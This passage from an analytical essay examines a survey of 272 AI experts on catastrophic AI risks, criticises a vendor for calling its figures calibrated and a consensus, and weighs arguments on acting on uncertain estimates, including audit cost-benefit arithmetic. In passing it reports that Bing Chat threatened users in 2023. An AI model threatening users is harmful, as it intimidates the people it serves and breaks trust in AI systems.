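As a footnote in the paper correctly states, the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A few days after the study came out, Airia's *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About* (2026) described it as "the closest thing the field has to a calibrated expert consensus". Airia sells software for managing AI risk, and its post ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration.

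The severity figures should not be called calibrated or a consensus. Forecasts are calibrated if events that people call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, and nobody has checked this panel's probabilities against outcomes. The panel also did not reach a consensus on severity, because its members' estimates differed sharply. Airia's phrase "the closest thing" might be a fair comparison with other surveys, but later in the post Airia drops the qualification and calls the study "a calibrated probability map".

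Airia also attributes the "intolerable" verdict to frameworks "including ISO 31000 and the NIST AI RMF", an international standard for risk management and a US government guide to AI risk. Saeri and colleagues cite both, but for advice on setting priorities. A reader of the post would think that two well-known standards set a limit that AI has exceeded, but the limit came from guidance on dams. Airia then tells company managers that 18 of the 24 risks have already crossed the threshold, which presents an average of varied opinions as a measured breach of a standard.

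Events through late 2030 will test the estimates only weakly. Even if 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then, there would be a 15 percent chance that none occurred, and overlap between the risks would make that chance higher. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore lower confidence in the panel without proving it wrong, and people would first have to agree on whether losses from ordinary cybercrime already count as one.

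### Acting on uncalibrated concern

A lack of calibration doesn't by itself mean governments should ignore such estimates. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can stop the evidence from appearing. Casper also co-authored the 272-expert paper, so the two works are not fully independent.

Casper and colleagues begin their case with gaps in what outsiders can know. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. They point out that nine successful launches of the space shuttle Challenger contributed to engineers neglecting warnings before the launch that destroyed it. They also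 describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more research.

The historical comparison is weaker than the rest. People remember the warnings that proved right and forget those that came to nothing. By the 1960s doctors could also compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, which is much stronger evidence than a survey of opinion about future AI.

Casper and colleagues quote opponents who draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI Snake Oil* that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions", and think policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. A group of 17 researchers that includes Rishi Bommasani wants a high standard of evidence before governments make heavy policy commitments. Casper and colleagues reply that five of the 17 had ties to companies that the group's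 article did not disclose. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the group's argument.

The two sides are closer on cheap measures than on expensive ones because a cheap measure can be worthwhile even if the risk is much lower than the panel estimates. Suppose an audit scheme costs $100 million over five years and cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth. If that chance is 20 percent, the scheme saves $2 billion on average. If the panel has exaggerated tenfold and the chance is 2 percent, it still saves $200 million, and it pays for itself unless the chance is below 1 percent. A halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion wouldn't pay for itself in money even if it removed a 20 percent chance entirely, since the average saving would be $20 billion. The case for a halt would have to rest on deaths or lost freedom, and would need better estimates of those.

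A government can act on a rough estimate when every plausible value would lead to the same decision. But the effect of a measure such as audits is also a guess, and the 272-expert study didn't cover the effects of particular measures. A government also can't choose between risks on expert concern alone when the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

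Casper and colleagues recommend introducing rules about how companies work, such as documentation and disclosure requirements, before rules about what they may build. Similarly, while dam engineers are still investigating a dam whose safety is in doubt, they may monitor it more closely or stockpile repair materials, even if they can't calculate how much this reduces the risk. Compulsory AI incident reports would also begin to provide the record of outcomes that forecasters need to calibrate their estimates.
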